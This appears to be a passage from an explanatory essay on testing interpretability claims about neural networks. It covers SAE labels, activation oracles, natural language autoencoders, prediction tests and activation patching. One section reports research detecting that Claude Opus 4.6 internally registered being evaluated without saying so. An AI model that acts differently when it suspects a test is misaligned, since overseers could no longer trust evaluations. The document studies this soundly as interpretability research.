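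Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a unit's apparent meaning can depend on which texts are used to interpret it. They ran more than 600,000 sentences from four collections through BERT and read the ten that most activated each unit in a sample. For unit 221, the top questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a collection of Wikipedia passages opened with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940". In the top sentences from novels, characters pulled things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Any one of these collections would have led an analyst to a convincing but different name for the unit.

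Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested the readers. Two people read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the set came from a unit, a random direction or a random draw.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both readers saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most activating for a unit | 25 | 20 | 2 |
| Most activating for a random direction | 33 | 27 | 6 |
| At random | 29 | 4 | 11 |

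At least one reader saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets, so a single reader's impression is weak evidence. Both readers agreed on a pattern far more often in the top-activating sets, so most of those patterns really were in the sentences. But random directions produced agreed patterns as often as the units did, and the units averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The blind readers therefore learned little about the units, even though they had described the sentences correctly.

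Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours at the edge of one region, which is why they resemble each other. Some directions did behave consistently. For 1.9% of the pairs of a unit and a common word, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the unit's activation in all four collections. By chance, about 1.7% of pairs would show a steady trend in one collection, and almost none would show one in all four.

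The obvious precaution is to draw examples from several kinds of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) did this in response to Bolukbasi and colleagues, taking each unit's examples from at least two sources within a large mixed collection.

### Coffee, coffins and blind tests of labels

More varied text does not help if the strongest examples cannot reveal that the label is wrong. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's published SAE results using public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. One latent was labelled "references to coffee", but it responded to the token "coff", and so to "coffin" as well. When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

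A latent labelled as Morocco similarly responded to "mor" in other words, and one labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences also responded to exposure in photography. A second coffee latent, from a different layer, matched its label in English, German and Japanese. Ronge and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the examples do not show how common such errors are.

Intruder detection is a blind test that needs no label. A reader sees four texts that activate the latent and one that does not, in random order, and picks the odd one out. A reader who guesses will be right in about 4 of 20 rounds, and has a 1% chance of being right in 9 or more. Success shows that the active texts share something noticeable, but not what it is. The coffin latent would probably pass, since a sentence about football is easy to spot among four about coffee.

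To test a latent's label, a reader who has seen only the label predicts which new texts will activate the latent. The usual automated score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. SAEs trained on random networks can also score well, so a good score supports the label but not a claim about what the network learned.

In an invented example, a latent that responds only to "coff" is tested on 10,000 new passages. It is active in 100 of them, of which 90 contain "coffee" and 10 contain "coffin". It is inactive in another 30 that mention espresso or cappuccino but not "coffee". An analyst who reads ten of the active passages at random has a 33% chance of seeing no "coffin" passages. If "coffee" activates the latent more strongly than "coffin" does, the ten most strongly activating passages may contain no "coffin" either, so the analyst labels the latent "coffee".

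| | Latent active | Latent inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Passage is about coffee | 90 | 30 |
| Passage is not about coffee | 10 | 9,870 |

The label correctly predicts whether the latent activates on 9,960 passages, or 99.6%. A label that matched no passages would still be right 99% of the time, because the latent is nearly always inactive. Counting each kind of error separately is more informative. The label misses 10 of the 100 activations, and 30 of the 120 passages it matches are false alarms.

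Many tests use equal numbers of active and inactive passages. This avoids the inflated score, but the result then depends on which inactive passages the tester chooses. With 30 active passages, the label is typically right about 27. If the tester adds 30 random inactive passages, the label will probably be right about all of them, for a score of 57 out of 60, or 95%. If the tester instead adds the 30 passages about espresso, the label is wrong about all of them and scores 45%, which is below chance. The label "words containing 'coff'" scores 100% both times. A good test therefore needs active passages from the whole range of activation strengths, to expose misses, and inactive passages that nearly fit the label, to expose false alarms.

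### When a language model writes the label

An SAE has too many latents for people to label by hand, so language models now write most of the labels. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the ones that Ronge and colleagues examined. A language model has no professional stake in the answer, but it usually reads the same top-activating examples that a person would. If those examples are all about coffee, it can't notice that the latent also fires on "coffin". It has also learned from human writing which themes are likely, so "coffee" is as natural a guess for the model as for us. And if it is asked for a label, it will normally produce one even when the texts have nothing in common.

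Using the same model to write and score a label can hide these errors, because it may interpret a vague phrase the same way both times. The scorer should not be given the original examples, and ideally it should be a different model. Language models make blinding easier in one respect, because a new session contains nothing from the earlier one. They can also check thousands of near misses, which would exhaust a human reader.

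### Models that describe activations in words

Some newer methods don't use examples. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer plain-English questions about another model's activations, such as whether that model is confident about what it has just written. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports a small test on a model's description of the film *Her*, in which three of fourteen details were wrong. The oracle flagged three statements, two of which were errors. Asking the model itself follow-up questions worked about as well.

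That comparison matters because an oracle can get the right answer in other ways. Activations carry a lot of information about the nearby text, so an oracle can recover the text and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. It is also a capable language model, so it can answer from its own knowledge.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities with earlier methods of this kind in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They first gave a copy of the model the original text and the question but no activations. On six types of fact, such as a country's currency, this text-only version of Llama averaged 64%, the same as the better of two methods that read the activations. With Ministral, the text-only version did better, at 68% against 61%. So high scores on these questions are not evidence that a method reads anything beyond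 the input.

Li and colleagues then trained a target model on biographies of invented people with invented attributes. Neither method recovered a single attribute from the target's activations. This result is hard to interpret because the attributes may not have been in the layers that the methods read. In a related experiment with at most ten possible answers per question, a probe on the activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time.

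The reverse experiment is more damaging. Li and colleagues trained the describing model, but not the target, on facts about the invented people. One of the methods then gave answers matching those facts 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Lucky guesses could account for the lower figures but probably not for 45%. The describing model was reporting facts from its own training, not from the target's activations.

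*Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes an experiment much like Wood's, in which the words stayed the same and the model's situation changed. A model worked through maths problems, some of which lacked a necessary measurement. The researchers selected 54 neutral fragments of its reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle activations for the same words from both kinds of problem. The oracle gave the same answer for both in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified what was missing, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when the problem was complete. A probe on the same activations would have helped show whether they encoded the difference.

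The researchers also removed the activations, which is even closer to taking away the prism. They asked about subjects that Chinese models tend to censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. On some prompts, the oracle's answers revealed more without the activations than with them. The oracle was a fine-tuned copy of the censored model, and the fine-tuning seemed to have weakened its censorship.

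Other results in the same work favour the oracle. When the researchers nudged a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, its text hardly changed and a text-only reader noticed nothing, but the oracle detected the shift. They also asked the oracle, at some 2,300 points in a model's reasoning, why the model was about to change course. About 100 of the oracle's answers were correct, specific, and not ones a language model could give from the preceding text alone. Oracles therefore do sometimes read the activations, but a user cannot tell from an answer whether the oracle did so. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) note that the answers come without a measure of confidence. They recommend having the oracle score each possible answer when an auditor can list the answers in advance.

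Text inversion is easier to rule out when a model is trained to keep a word secret. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models trained to hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow" without ever saying the word. Descriptions of their activations contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. Copying the nearby text could not produce the word, but a reader might guess "moon" from a hint about tides. The descriptions therefore still need to be compared with guesses made from the text alone.

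### Descriptions that work without being true

The descriptions in that experiment came from a natural language autoencoder, a method developed at Anthropic and presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). One language model turns an activation into a short text, and a second rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Training rewards texts that allow an accurate reconstruction. This looks like an ideal blind test, because the second model never receives the activation itself.

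A description of a network's activations can help a reader identify the right text and still be false. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. A language model that saw only an autoencoder's description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. Yet the original text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions. For a sentence about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

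Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies the activation, which a text can do without describing the activation correctly. The wrong names above still indicate that the sentence gives a performer's real name and that the surname ends in something like "-zell". If the second model has learned to use such clues, the false details don't make the reconstruction worse. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on three models, false and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

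Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already reported false details, and they advise readers to trust themes over specifics, especially themes that recur at neighbouring tokens. But both groups checked claims about the input text. A claim about what the model is thinking, such as "this is a safety evaluation", can be true even if nothing in the text supports it.

Nobody can look up whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that ought to affect the belief. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript of Claude Opus 4.6 and counted the transcript if any description mentioned a test. Of 50 ordinary coding sessions, 2 counted, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 real evaluations, and in seven of those Claude never mentioned a test in its own words. The describing model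 might have recognised a famous benchmark from the text, but that explains the results of a second experiment less well. There, they kept the prompts the same and pushed Claude's activations towards or away from "I am being tested". The rate rose when they pushed towards it and fell when they pushed away. They use the rate to compare conditions, not to measure how strongly Claude believes it is being tested.

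Researchers can also build cases where the answer is known, as Evans and Maunder did with their disc. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) fills in fixed templates for a story and a marketplace, so the true content of each activation is known exactly, and then judges each claim in a description separately. Such tests should count misses as well as false claims. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports oracles that failed to name a concept even though a probe could still find it inside the oracle. Their wrong answers were usually confident, so an oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that it is absent.

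## Predicting something the pattern was not fitted to

A blind reader can confirm that a name fits a set of examples, but the analyst may have chosen the name to fit such examples. Predicting something that played no part in finding the pattern is a harder test. The Titius-Bode formula passed such a test with Uranus and failed one with Neptune.

The Bayes factor measures how strongly a successful prediction supports an account of how a model works. Suppose a researcher uses such an account to predict which one of ten new prompts the model will get wrong. The prediction has a 90% chance of coming true if the account is right, but only a 10% chance if it is wrong, because the researcher is then guessing. A success therefore has a Bayes factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9. A close fit to old data is usually much weaker evidence, because a researcher who can adjust the account will probably find a good fit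 whether or not the account is right.

Some correct predictions are also weak evidence. If the researcher predicts only that the model will get at least one of the ten prompts wrong, and most models would, the Bayes factor is close to 1. A correct prediction is also weak evidence if the researcher made many predictions and reported only the ones that came true.

A prediction also cannot support one explanation over another that predicts the same result. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation system that seems to track gender but may instead track professions that usually go with one gender. Repeating the analysis gives results consistent with both explanations, so researchers need new data on which the two predict different results.

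The prediction does not have to come before the measurement. What matters is whether the data influenced the pattern.

### The lines of hydrogen

Hot hydrogen gives off light at a few sharp wavelengths, which appear as separate lines when a prism spreads the light out. Attempts to find a formula for these wavelengths had failed, according to Volker Thomsen, before a university colleague named Hagenbach persuaded the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer to try. Balmer worked from Anders Ångström's precise measurements of four lines. In *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen*, published in 1885, he gave the formula

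λ = h × m² / (m² − 2²)

Here λ is the wavelength, h is 3,645.6 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and m is 3, 4, 5 or 6 for the four lines. The measured values below come from a table in Balmer's paper, reproduced in *Balmer's formula*.

| m | m²/(m² − 4) | Formula (Å) | Measured (Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9/5 | 6,562.1 | 6,562.1 |
| 4 | 4/3 | 4,860.8 | 4,860.7 |
| 5 | 25/21 | 4,340.0 | 4,340.1 |
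| 6 | 9/8 | 4,101.3 | 4,101.2 |
| 7 | 49/45 | 3,969.7 | 3,969 |
| 8 | 16/15 | 3,888.6 | 3,887.5 |
| 9 | 81/77 | 3,835.0 | 3,834 |
| 10 | 25/24 | 3,797.5 | 3,795 |
| 11 | 121/117 | 3,770.2 | 3,767.5 |

Balmer searched for a formula that would produce the first four lines, so those matches are less impressive than they look. He then calculated where a fifth line should be. *magic numbers of quantum* (2011) recounts that he learned from Hagenbach that the astronomer William Huggins had already found that line and several more. If the fifth line had been equally likely to be anywhere between the fourth line and 3,645.6 ångströms, the shortest wavelength the formula allows, its chance of falling within 1 ångström of the prediction would have been about 0.4%.

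In his second note, *Zweite Notiz über die Spectrallinien des Wasserstoffs*, Balmer reported that Huggins's other lines also fitted, apart from a small discrepancy that grew with m. By modern measurements, all five extra lines in the table are within half an ångström of the formula, so most of the discrepancy was error in the older measurements.

Balmer had no explanation for his formula. Written in terms of 1/λ, it becomes

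1/λ = R × (1/2² − 1/m²)

where R = 4/h, or about 109,700 per centimetre. Michigan State University's *Balmer and Rydberg* describes how Johannes Rydberg replaced the 2 with other whole numbers and so accounted for hydrogen's ultraviolet and infrared lines as well. Balmer died in 1898, and as the Linda Hall Library notes, he never learned how Niels Bohr made sense of the formula. In 1913 Bohr proposed that hydrogen's electron can have only certain energies, which depend on 1/m², and that each line comes from a drop between two of them. He also calculated R from the electron's charge and mass and Planck's constant, and came within about 6% of the measured value. Nobody had fitted those three numbers to hydrogen's lines.

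### Whole-number atomic weights

Some predictions from a real regularity can also fail because someone has stated the regularity wrongly. In 1815 the English physician William Prout proposed that every element's atomic weight is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Many weights came close, but chlorine's was about 35.5, and better measurements gave much the same value.

In 1901 the physicist Robert Strutt calculated that the probability of the measured atomic weights being so close to whole numbers by chance was no more than about 1 in 1,000. In today's values, the weights of the ten lightest elements differ from the nearest whole numbers by a total of 0.47. If each difference were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5, the chance of a total of s or less (for s up to 0.5) would be (2s)ⁿ/n! for n elements. With n = 10, that is about 1 in 6 million.

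The explanation was isotopes, atoms of one element that differ in weight. By 1920 Francis Aston had separated chlorine atoms by weight and found two kinds, with weights of almost exactly 35 and 37. Ordinary chlorine is about three-quarters the lighter kind, so its average weight is near 35.5. An individual atom's weight is close to a whole number, the number of protons and neutrons in its nucleus. Prout's unit was also slightly wrong, since oxygen weighs 15.87 if hydrogen weighs exactly 1.

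Supporters of the Titius-Bode formula excused Neptune without learning anything new about the planet, but the revised rule for chlorine made a prediction about separated atoms that Aston could test. An interpreter whose label fails on some texts can also revise the label and test the revision. Changing "coffee" to "words containing 'coff'" is worthwhile if the new label correctly predicts the latent's response to untested words.

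### Murmurations of elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Number theorists count its solutions in the arithmetic of a clock with p hours, where p is a prime number, and add one for a "point at infinity". They then record a_p = p + 1 − (that total). For y² = x³ + x + 1 and p = 5, there are eight solutions, so the total is nine and a₅ = 6 − 9 = −3. A curve's rank is the number of independent solutions it has in ordinary fractions, and is much harder to find.

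Douglas and Lee (2025), in *Mathematical Data Science*, describe how Lee and three colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish curves of rank 0 from curves of rank 1 using a_p for 300 primes. The classifier was nearly 99% accurate. When they applied PCA, the weights in the first component rose and fell in waves as the primes increased.

PCA can produce waves from a random walk, so these waves might have been an artefact. To check, the researchers dropped PCA and averaged a_p over thousands of curves of the same rank and similar complexity. The averages still oscillated, and those for rank 0 and rank 1 repeatedly crossed, which nobody had expected. The waves became known as murmurations, after the shifting patterns of starling flocks.

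Andrew Sutherland plotted the averages for five ranges of complexity that shared no curves and found the same pattern in each. Further computation revealed murmurations in related mathematical objects. In 2023 Nina Zubrilina proved that they occur in modular forms, a family of functions closely connected to elliptic curves. People interpreting neural networks will rarely get a proof, but they can copy the earlier steps by looking for the pattern in separate data, without the method that first revealed it.

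### Measuring prediction in bits

Probes already make predictions when researchers test them on new examples, but accuracy alone does not show how many examples the probe needed. Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* measures this with an online code. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have a network's activations, and Alice has to send Bob the labels. They split the examples into blocks. Alice sends the first block without any help from a probe. They then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, use them to shorten the next block, and repeat. The total length in bits is

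L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and p(yᵢ) is the probability that the latest probe gives to the correct label. The sum covers every label after the first block. No probe has trained on the labels it is predicting, so each block is a new test.

Suppose 80 reviews, each favourable or unfavourable, are split into blocks of 10, 10, 20 and 40. The table shows two networks. For simplicity, the probe assigns the same probability to every correct label in a block.

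| Block | Network A: probability | Bits | Network B: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | none | 10.0 | none | 10.0 |
| Next 10 | 0.80 | 3.2 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| Next 20 | 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 14.7 |
| Last 40 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 3.0 |
| **Total** | | **19.2** | | **37.7** |

The probes finish equally good, but network B's labels take almost twice as many bits because its probe needed more examples.

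Voita and Titov found that a probe on ELMo's lowest layer was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each word an arbitrary tag, than on real parts of speech (96.3% against 93.7%). Accuracy was therefore misleading, but the online code was shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the arbitrary ones (302 kilobits). In the next layer up, the figures were 96 and 515 kilobits.

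Researchers still use the method. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a version in which the probe updates after every label. A short code shows that a property is easy to learn from the activations, but it can't rule out a correlated property if the two occur together in every block.

### Addition on a circle

Interpreters have tested few algorithms' predictions as thoroughly as those of the one described in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, like arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours. The network trained on 30% of the possible pairs and soon memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it also began to get nearly all the other pairs right, a delayed improvement called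 grokking.

Nanda and colleagues read an algorithm from the weights. The network first places each number a on a circle by computing cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the circle's frequency. It then combines the two inputs using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

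With k = 1, an answer off by one would still score 0.998. The network avoids such near-ties by adding the scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

Waves in the weights suggested this algorithm, which also makes predictions about other parts of the network. The identity requires the two products on its right-hand side to have equal and opposite weights. For one frequency, Nanda and colleagues measured 44.6 and −43.6. The network produces about 1.4 million (113³) scores. A sum of five cosines with five fitted weights explained 95% of their variance, and replacing the real scores with this sum cut the network's error on new pairs by about 80%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores increased the error substantially, while removing everything else reduced it by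 70%.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked the circuit's growth during training and found that it formed well before the network's answers improved. However, they did this in retrospect, using the final frequencies, and they acknowledge that they could not predict when grokking would happen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes later work by Varma and colleagues, who explained grokking as a competition between memorising and general solutions. Their account predicted that a network could lose its general solution or acquire only part of one, and they then observed both effects.

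*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies which frequency each neuron learns in a simpler two-layer network. It proves that frequencies compete within a neuron, and that the winner depends on the neuron's random starting weights. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights grows fastest.

The addition algorithm also helped explain networks trained to multiply modulo 113, in which researchers had found no clear frequencies. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, relabelled each number with the exponent of 3 that produces it. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so multiplying them means adding 2 and 3 to get 3⁵. If the network uses the addition algorithm on these exponents, clear frequencies should appear after relabelling.

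They did. With the original labels, none of the network's 512 neurons responded mainly to one frequency, but after relabelling, 496 did. The relabelling comes from the mathematics of multiplication, so Nguyen did not have to search for one that worked. The same mechanism appeared in about 80% of training runs.

### One circle, two algorithms

A circle in the embeddings is not enough to determine which algorithm uses it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of small transformer to add modulo 59. Both placed the numbers on circles. One kind used ordinary attention and seemed to follow the algorithm above, which Zhong and colleagues named Clock. The other gave both inputs constant attention, and they proposed that it used a different algorithm, which they named Pizza.

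Pizza averages the positions of the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 5 average to a point on the line from the centre to 3, and so do 2 and 4. The numbers 7 and 11 also add up to 6 on this clock, but their average lies on the opposite side, towards 9. Each answer therefore has its own line through the centre, like a pair of pizza slices. Opposite numbers average to the centre itself, so the network cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8 this way.

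The two algorithms give different scores for a possible answer c:

| Algorithm | Score from one circle |
|---|---|
| Clock | cos(w(a + b − c)) |
| Pizza | \|cos(w(a − b)/2)\| × cos(w(a + b − c)) |

Only Pizza predicts that a correct answer's score will depend on the difference between the inputs, and in the constant-attention network it did. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, this network's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences, while the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores. The Clock formula explained 75%, which an analyst who had not considered Pizza might have accepted as a good fit.

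Zhong and colleagues confirmed one step of the Pizza algorithm only by listing a layer's outputs for every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) investigated how the layer performs that step.

Two later papers dispute the division into two algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of one strategy, in which each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of candidates and the groups for several frequencies overlap at the right answer. Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, so each doubling of the modulus adds about the same number. The counts in several kinds of network closely matched this prediction.

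Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), concluding that Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They proved that if each neuron treats the two inputs alike, the signals entering the neurons should form a flat disc, as Pizza's averages do. If a neuron's responses to the two inputs are independent, the signals should form a torus, a doughnut shape that here needs four dimensions. They ran PCA on two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one of each kind. Both gave a disc, with over 99% of the variance in two components. A network that received the inputs separately gave the torus, which shows that PCA does not always produce a disc. The two kinds of attention also gave similar results across hundreds of trained networks.

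These results seriously weaken the claim that ordinary attention produces Clock. The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the outputs remain, so whether there are one or two algorithms depends partly on how much detail the description includes. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the mechanism as Clock. The circles and the final cosine scores are better supported, because the rival accounts include them. For the same reason, Nanda and colleagues' successful predictions about those parts could not settle how the network combines its inputs.

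### Behaviour on unseen data

An interpretation can also predict what a network will do with unfamiliar inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. A model could get every training example right by checking either that a string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or that the brackets were properly nested. The two rules give different answers for "())(", which has two of each bracket but closes one pair before opening it.

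All the models learned the training task almost perfectly, but they followed different rules on strings like this one. Li and colleagues examined the models' attention heads on familiar strings only, and tried to predict from them which rule each model would follow. Some heads distinguished positions where too many brackets had closed from other positions. Models with at least one such head usually followed the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings. The single-layer models had no such heads, and none of them learned that rule.

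Li and colleagues tested whether these heads carry out the nesting rule by forcing them to spread their attention evenly. In models whose heads consistently attended to the misplaced brackets, performance on the rule fell, as expected. But performance improved in models with a more common type of head, whose target depended on how the string ended, so those heads had been interfering with the rule even though they predicted that a model would follow it.

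In another experiment, 79 models turned English statements into questions, and one attention pattern again predicted which grammatical rule each model would follow. But disrupting the pattern left their behaviour essentially unchanged.

Li and colleagues argue that using a pattern to predict a model's behaviour is useful even if the pattern does not cause that behaviour. A barometer helps to forecast rain without causing it. But predictions from the pattern depend on a correlation across many similar models, and they may fail if someone changes how the models are trained. A successful prediction is therefore only indirect evidence that the model uses the pattern.

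### Registering predictions in advance

An honest researcher can still forget which predictions they made before seeing a result, or decide afterwards that the result was close enough to what they predicted. Registration prevents this by recording the prediction and the rule for judging it in a dated document before the test.

For example, a researcher who thinks a direction encodes sentiment might choose 500 restaurant reviews that nobody has run through the model. The document would name the model, the layer and the direction, and predict that a random favourable review will score higher than a random unfavourable one at least 85% of the time. It would also include the prediction of a rival hypothesis, such as that the direction only detects words like "awful". In that case, among reviews without such words, the favourable review should score higher little more than 50% of the time. The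 document would say which results count as failure and which examples the researcher may exclude.

Several 2026 studies of neural networks have registered predictions, and their records include disappointing results:

- *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) lists every registered prediction with its outcome. When a clear trend misses its threshold, it reports both the failure and the size of the trend.
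- *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each analysis as registered, exploratory or devised afterwards. It calls an improvement of 6.4 percentage points "unclear" because the threshold was 8.25.
- *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which examines automated scoring of labels for neurons, records outcomes such as "not shown" and "not resolved" under rules it had fixed earlier.
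- *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merging models, attached a confidence to each of 14 predictions. Seven held, four failed and three had mixed results.

Stating confidence also lets readers check, over many predictions, whether those made with 80% confidence come true about 80% of the time.

Registration is easier to abuse here than in a clinical trial. Patients take months to recover, but anyone can run a public model in minutes, see the answer and then write the "prediction". A date in the researcher's own files does not rule this out. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of communicating language models, used timestamps and a digital fingerprint of each file, and describes these as local records, "not a third-party registry". Filing the document with an outside registry proves when it existed,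 but the writer could still have seen the answer beforehand.

*Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), which studies networks that model fluids, used stronger safeguards. Its software would not open two of the studies' sealed test sets until the researchers had committed an unaltered plan, and they opened every test set only once. They reported their one amendment, which they made seven minutes after committing the first plan and before evaluating anything. They committed that first plan before training any of the study's models, so they had no finished network to look at.

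## Intervening on the network and ruling out rival explanations

Zhang and colleagues found another property that a probe could read but the network hardly used. In transformers trained on gene activity, they trained a probe to predict a cell's state, represented by three numbers that mostly reflect how many genes the measurement had detected. The probe reached an R² of 0.87. But when they swapped the values along the probe's directions between two cells, the swap transferred only 0.23% of the difference between the cells' outputs, less than swapping along random directions did.

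An intervention directly tests whether a network uses an internal value. If changing the value changes the output for the same input, the output depends on that value, at least under the conditions the intervention created. The result can mislead because those conditions may differ from the network's normal operation.

### Ablation, patching and interchange interventions

Ablation removes part of a network's computation. An analyst ablates an attention head by replacing its output with zeros or with its output on another prompt, and ablates a direction by subtracting only the part of the activation that lies along it. In the simplified example from the start, "great" has the activation (2, 1, 0) and scores 3 on the direction (1, 1, 0). Subtracting 1.5 × (1, 1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 0), which scores 0.

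If the network gets worse at a task after an ablation, it relied on the part the analyst removed, but the ablation does not show what that part did. Part of the damage may come from giving later layers values they do not normally receive.

Activation patching replaces a value with one from another input, so it can test what the value means. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give this example:

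1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one part, such as an attention head.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that part's activation with the saved one.
3. Check whether the model now continues with "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If it does, the part can carry the information that decides the city. An analyst can also patch a single direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. "Awful" has the activation (−1, −2, 1) and scores −3. We give "great" the same score by subtracting 3 × (1, 1, 0) from its activation, which gives (−1, −2, 0) and leaves its third number unchanged.

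An interchange intervention uses patching to test a whole algorithm. Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. An analyst thinks the network first computes whether the left pair matches (L) and whether the right pair matches (R), then answers "yes" if L and R are the same.

| Input | Left pair | Right pair | L | R | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
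| First | red, red | blue, green | true | false | no |
| Second | red, blue | green, green | false | true | no |
| First, with L from the second | red, red | blue, green | false | false | yes |

The analyst runs the network on the first input but replaces the activations that supposedly store L with those from the second. The algorithm predicts "yes" after this swap, although the network answers "no" to each input on its own. A patch that only copied the second input's answer would give "no" and fail the test. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

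Analysts rarely know in advance where a network stores L. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the right directions automatically, adjusting them until swaps have the predicted effect as often as possible. This makes it powerful, but the search will also find any direction that produces the effect, whatever the reason.

### An effect through an inactive pathway

Makelov and colleagues show how such a search can go wrong with a network that simply copies its input. The input x produces three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and the output is

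0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the signal from the input to the output. h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. h₂ could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in values from a run with the input 5. Patching h₃ changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. We can instead leave h₃ alone and patch along the direction (1, 1, 0). The first run scores 1 on this direction and the second scores 5, so the patch adds 2 × (1, 1, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

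The patch changed the output by moving the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected value into the dormant value, h₂, which has no effect in normal use. An analyst who saw only the outputs would wrongly conclude that the network stores its input along (1, 1, 0).

Large models have many dimensions that make this possible. For example, each layer of GPT-2 small includes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which turns 768 numbers into 3,072 and then back into 768. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 middle dimensions are therefore disconnected from the MLP's output.

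Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads pass on a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. If an analyst patches in the position signal from a prompt with the names in the other order, the model should switch to "John".

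Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for this signal in the MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total of the outputs from every part of the model. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A 100% reduction leaves the model with no preference, and a larger reduction means it prefers the wrong name.

| Patch | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
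|---|---|---|
| MLP: fitted direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: the same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: all values | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: fitted direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: the same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: all values | 123.6% | 54.8% |

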